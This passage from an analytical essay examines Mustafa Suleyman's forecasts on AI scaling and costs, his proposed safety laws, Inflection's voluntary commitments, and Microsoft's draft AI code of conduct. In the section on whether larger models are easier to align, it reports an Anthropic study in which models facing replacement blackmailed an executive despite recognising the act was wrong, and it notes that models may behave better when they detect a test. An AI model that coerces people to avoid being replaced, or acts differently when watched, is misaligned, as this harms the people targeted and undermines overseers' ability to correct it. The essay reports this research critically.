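Models nevertheless improved about as much as someone expecting a thousandfold increase might have hoped. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that each year, better model designs, data and training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with about a sixth of the compute needed the year before.

A sixfold improvement each year multiplies to 216 over three years. If a company also uses five times as much compute, the combined gain is about 1,080. So a 2026 model trained with 10²⁶ operations could be about as capable as one trained with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute using 2023 methods. The close match is partly luck, because five times is the upper limit for most Claude models, and if the true rate of improvement were fourfold a year, the combined gain would be only 320.

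Suleyman partly foresaw this. He told Wiblin that models would keep getting smaller and more efficient for at least three to five years, but he expected the savings to come mainly in running them. His larger mistake was saying that the total compute needed for training "doesn't go down hugely". He also underestimated the savings in running models, and told Moonshots that his greatest surprise was how far that cost had fallen, by about a hundredfold in two years.

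He still expects the thousandfold increase. Lichtenberg reports that in December 2026 Suleyman said training runs with 1,000 times today's computation were already "baked into the system". Suleyman was counting from a later starting point than before, and Lichtenberg gives no date for these runs.

### The $10 billion training run

Suleyman was more cautious than many of his peers in forecasting training costs. People were talking about a single training run that would cost $10 billion, which he told Wiblin was "five years away, at least", meaning September 2028 or later. He couldn't see how anyone would spend that much in six months. Assuming a rent of $2 an hour per chip, $10 billion would pay for about 1.1 million H100s for half a year, or 50 times as many as Inflection planned to own.

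So far he looks right. At the same assumed rent, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. That excludes salaries, failed runs and the many smaller preliminary experiments, but even several times that amount is far below $10 billion. A company could still train something much larger before the deadline, especially if the thousandfold runs he now expects come soon.

The cost forecast is hard to reconcile with his prediction of models 1,000 times larger within three years. Such a training run would have cost about $28 billion on H100s. Suleyman said that each new generation of chips gives two to three times as many operations per dollar, so one generation would cut the cost to between $9 billion and $14 billion. He would have needed two new generations within three years for both forecasts to be comfortably right.

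## What rules did he ask for, and what did Inflection promise?

Wiblin asked which safety promises should become law for all major AI laboratories in the United States and Britain, and Suleyman named three. Companies should submit to audits of the size of their newest models, a legal framework should stop models from helping people make weapons, and nobody should use the models for electioneering. By December 2026 the EU and three American states had laws that partly covered the first two, but the third had made almost no progress.

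### Scale audits

The audit would begin by asking a company, "What size is your latest model?" The company would state how much compute it had used, and an outsider could check the figure against the number of chips, how long they ran and how much electricity they drew. Suleyman wanted more openness partly because he didn't believe his competitors. He doubted Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 ("Come on"), and he rejected Wiblin's suggestion that Anthropic was trying not to be the first to train at each new scale.

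Such an audit is fairly cheap, and it can give a government warning before a company finishes a model. But the amount of computation used to train a model has become a poor guide to its ability. In California's law on frontier models, legislators set a threshold in 2025 of more than 10²⁶ training operations to catch the most capable models. By Kaplan's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that threshold, including some that advanced the frontier.

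The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching it, and must keep records of the model's size and training compute for the regulator. This is close to what Suleyman asked for, although it relies on companies reporting honestly rather than routine inspections.

The closest American proposal is a bipartisan House draft from June 2026, which would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, although one of them had helped write it. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan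 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks November's midterm elections could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

### Help with weapons

Suleyman's second duty concerned models that coach people in making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or bombs in general. He said these abilities were "pretty easy to document" and that a model should not make it easier for people without specialist knowledge to build such weapons. One way to test this is to compare novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine.

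Listing the forbidden subjects is easier than testing whether a model helps with them. Testers can't let anyone build a real weapon, so they have to use harmless substitutes and then judge how well the results apply to real weapons. Vaccine researchers also ask many of the same questions as would-be attackers. Suleyman said it "just should not be possible" for a model to lower these barriers, but earlier in the same interview he said that nobody can completely eliminate the risk. A workable law would have to say how much extra help is too much, and he didn't suggest a figure.

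Existing laws mostly leave that decision to the companies. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with weapons, and to follow what they publish. The EU's rules go somewhat further, because the Commission can demand changes and fine companies.

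A Senate draft bill from September 2026 comes closest to a ban. It would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also override state AI laws, so if Congress weakened the blocking power before passing the bill, Americans could have less protection than some states give them now.

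### Elections

The election ban was the broadest of the three. Suleyman thought that a user should not be able to ask Pi whom it would vote for, or even how two candidates differ. He accepted that voters would lose some useful information, and agreed with Wiblin that companies could restore part of it once they knew how to do so safely. He acknowledged that campaigns could turn to open models, but still wanted big providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google to forbid political use in their terms of service. He thought this would make such use a little harder and perhaps "a little bit more taboo".

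Campaigns had started to use AI by then. In April 2023 the Republican National Committee released an advertisement that used only AI-generated images to show the disasters it expected if Joe Biden won a second term. A small label disclosed the use of AI. In January 2024 a political consultant sent thousands of New Hampshire voters phone calls in which an imitation of Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

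Suleyman's proposal combined two separate problems. A chatbot that refuses to compare candidates doesn't stop a campaign from making a fake video, and a voter it turns away may go to a worse source. A legal ban would also be hard to defend in the United States, where the Constitution strongly protects political speech. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI election content on those grounds.

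The EU regulates political advertising without banning AI from it. Since October 2025, advertisers there have had to label political ads and say who paid for them. Google and Meta stopped selling such ads in the EU rather than comply. The result is close to Suleyman's wish to "take it all off the table", though the companies didn't stop because of AI.

### Sharing flaws and hiring testers

Suleyman wanted a culture in which anyone who found a security flaw told the companies confidentially, and the public learned of it about 60 days later, much as security researchers already do with ordinary software. He left this off his list of legal duties because he thought it "a bit complicated". Flaws in models are harder to handle because a company may have to retrain a model to stop a jailbreak, the same jailbreak may work on several competitors' models, and nobody can repair the copies of an open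 model that people have already downloaded.

Companies have been slow to adopt the practice. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence of it at 16 companies up to the end of 2024. Nine shared safety information with other companies, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share it with the government. The researchers gave eight companies no credit for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The state laws and the EU's AI Act require companies to report serious incidents, but only after they happen.

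Suleyman preferred security-cleared testing firms to academics as outside examiners. But the company under examination would presumably pay the firm, giving it a reason to be lenient, and people who are good at breaking into networks may not know much about pathogens. A government body does not depend on the company for payment and can hire people with the missing expertise.

Suleyman hoped that Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023 would be a step toward legislation on audits. The summit produced no law, but the British government used it to launch what is now the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The institute is probably the closest existing body to the examiner he had in mind, though companies give it access voluntarily.

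### What Inflection signed

Inflection was one of seven companies that made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. They promised to:

1. test models for dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, both in-house and with outsiders;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights from theft;
4. reward outsiders who find flaws;
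5. help people to recognise AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish what their models can and can't do;
7. research risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy;
8. build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

The commitments carried no penalties, and nobody was assigned to check compliance. The July text also applied only to models "overall more powerful" than those then on the market, such as GPT-4. Inflection said its best model under Suleyman, Inflection-2.5, approached GPT-4's performance, so read literally, the text covered nothing Inflection released while he ran the company.

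Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. The first seven signatories scored as follows:

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon | 66.7% |
| Meta | 66.7% |
| Inflection | 36.7% |

The average for all 16 companies was 53%. Inflection got 11 points out of 30. Four of those were for labelling AI-generated audio and images, a category in which companies that made neither also got full marks. Inflection scored zero on protecting model weights, as did ten others. It earned a point for its trust and safety team, which checked models before launch and could block malicious users. Google was the only other company to earn that point.

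The result is partly unfair to Suleyman. The researchers counted only what companies had published by December 2024, nine months after he and most of the staff had left, and a small company may do more than it writes down. Still, Inflection had few public documents. Wang and colleagues note that it was the only one of the seven companies that didn't reply when MIT Technology Review asked them for a progress report after a year.

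In May 2023 Suleyman also signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Inflection published a short policy on frontier safety that autumn, when the British government asked companies for theirs before the summit. In May 2024, after Suleyman had left, Inflection and 15 other companies made further safety commitments at a summit in Seoul.

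### How Inflection tried to make Pi safe

Most of Pi's safety came from limiting its uses. Inflection built it to hold conversations and "deliberately designed the model not to be general", as Suleyman told Wiblin. It was not meant to write code, so it would have been less useful to hackers. Inflection also offered no public programming interface, which would have let other companies' software send requests to the model. Without one, a spammer would find it much harder to produce thousands of messages automatically.

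Inflection then wrote a policy for how Pi should behave and trained the model heavily on human feedback until it followed the policy closely. Suleyman said this work matched or beat the best in the field, but that Inflection had published nothing on it. His claim that no known jailbreak worked on Pi is likewise untested. He acknowledged that Pi's values and persuasiveness could still pose risks despite these measures.

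Critics in the AI safety community thought that Inflection treated safety as ordinary product quality and, unlike Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, had no real plan for misalignment. Suleyman's answers to Wiblin partly support this criticism. When Wiblin asked whether Inflection would develop methods that might work on much more capable models, he said "Yes, definitely", then described the same fine-tuning that everyone used. Training on human feedback depends on people recognising bad answers, which gets harder as the model's answers go beyond what those people know.

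His best defence was that Inflection didn't need such a plan while it stayed away from autonomy and recursive self-improvement. That limit was sensible for a company making a chatbot, but it was only a business decision, and nothing prevented Inflection or its staff from making a different one later.

### Did Inflection speed up the race?

Wiblin raised an objection from many listeners, that Suleyman's book called for "buying time, slowing down" while his company planned to train models far larger than GPT-4. Suleyman replied that a large chatbot was not dangerous in itself, and that others would build such models whether or not Inflection did.

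He also argued that building AI gave him influence. He said Inflection was at the White House because it was one of the leading companies, so he could help "shape the distribution of outcomes" and put safety at the front of the discussion. He said that safety researchers at the labs generally believed they had to work with the newest models, or they would always be a couple of years behind.

The point about research is fairly strong, since people can't study how a model fails if they have no access to it. But it is a better argument for giving researchers access to existing models than for starting another company to train new ones. Inflection's presence at the White House mattered less than he suggested, because the commitments required so little of anyone. Six larger companies also signed them, and it is hard to see what would have been different without Inflection.

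Inflection probably had little effect on the race while it was independent, because it never overtook the leaders. It may have had a larger effect afterwards. It had spent two years and over a billion dollars of investors' money assembling a team that could train large models, which then joined one of the richest companies in the world.

### Are larger models easier to align?

Suleyman had a more optimistic reason not to fear scale. He told Wiblin that alignment was one of the main abilities to emerge with every tenfold increase in compute. Developers found larger models easier to steer into "extremely nuanced and precise behaviours", he said, although people had predicted that models like GPT-3 would always be racist and toxic.

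This was a fair description of how chatbots talked. A more capable model understands instructions better, so it can follow a detailed policy on tone or offensive language. But that doesn't guarantee it will behave well when pursuing a goal. Experiments that Anthropic published in 2025 are a useful test of this.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave leading models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and several rival models usually responded by threatening to reveal the affair. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not end it. Some models acknowledged in their written reasoning that blackmail was wrong before going ahead. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, so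 blackmail would presumably be much rarer in practice.

Still, these models could recognise harmful conduct and engaged in it anyway. Greater capability helps models recognise harm, which is what Suleyman's evidence was about, but it did not reliably change their behaviour.

Later models may do better on such tests, which would give his optimism some support. But newer models aren't necessarily larger, and better training could explain any improvement. Newer models are also better at recognising when they are being tested. If they behave better for that reason, the result is weak evidence of how they would act in ordinary use.

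### Suleyman's safety policy at Microsoft

In March 2024 Suleyman and Simonyan left for Microsoft, which hired nearly all of Inflection's roughly 70 employees and paid the company $650 million to license its technology. Inflection used the money to pay back its investors. It kept Pi running but turned to business customers, and later that year it began selling access to its models through an API. Suleyman had previously pointed out that Inflection did not do this.

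He didn't keep his other limits either after moving to Microsoft, where he now leads work on superintelligence and supports work on self-improvement. TechRadar reported that at Microsoft's Build conference in 2026 he announced a coding model, MAI-Code-1, and the company's first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1.

According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft's contract with OpenAI for a time barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train. The cap was a commercial term, not a safety measure, but it was a binding limit on compute and stricter than the audits Suleyman had wanted the law to require. He called it "a big limitation" and announced his superintelligence team once Microsoft was free of it.

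In Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), Suleyman instead promised that Microsoft would stop work on any system that might "run away from us". A year later, he told Axios that companies should not build what they can't align. He also rejects "narratives about a race to AGI", as quoted by Cloud Wars, although Microsoft is competing with other AI companies for the same customers.

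The most detailed of these promises is the draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which Microsoft published on September 14, 2026. It runs to 37 pages, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, lists its main rules for the company's own models:

- They must not help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, or make malicious deepfakes, whatever a customer asks.
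- They must not resist correction or shutdown by authorised people.
- They must keep their reasoning visible and must not expand the goals they were given.
- Any other AI system to which they delegate work must follow rules at least as strict.

Under Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI, a model that completes its task by breaking a rule has failed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). This is sensible for agents, because the task can't then be an excuse for breaking a rule. The code deals with autonomy much more seriously than Suleyman did in 2023, and it includes his ban on help with weapons. But Microsoft wrote the code, can change it and will judge whether its own models comply. It opened the draft to six weeks of public comment and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

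Suleyman still wants outsiders involved. On the day the draft came out, he called on laboratories to coordinate, which he said "means disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties" (Herrera 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). This improves on the scale audit because laboratories would disclose what a model can do instead of how large it is. He would not say whether Microsoft would join any safety pact between the laboratories.

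Two days earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access inside the company. Suleyman told Herrera that laboratories had discussed this idea for years but still had to find a neutral third party, decide what its staff would do, set a start date and settle the details with regulators. These are real obstacles, but Microsoft could choose an evaluator for its own models without waiting for the rest of the industry.
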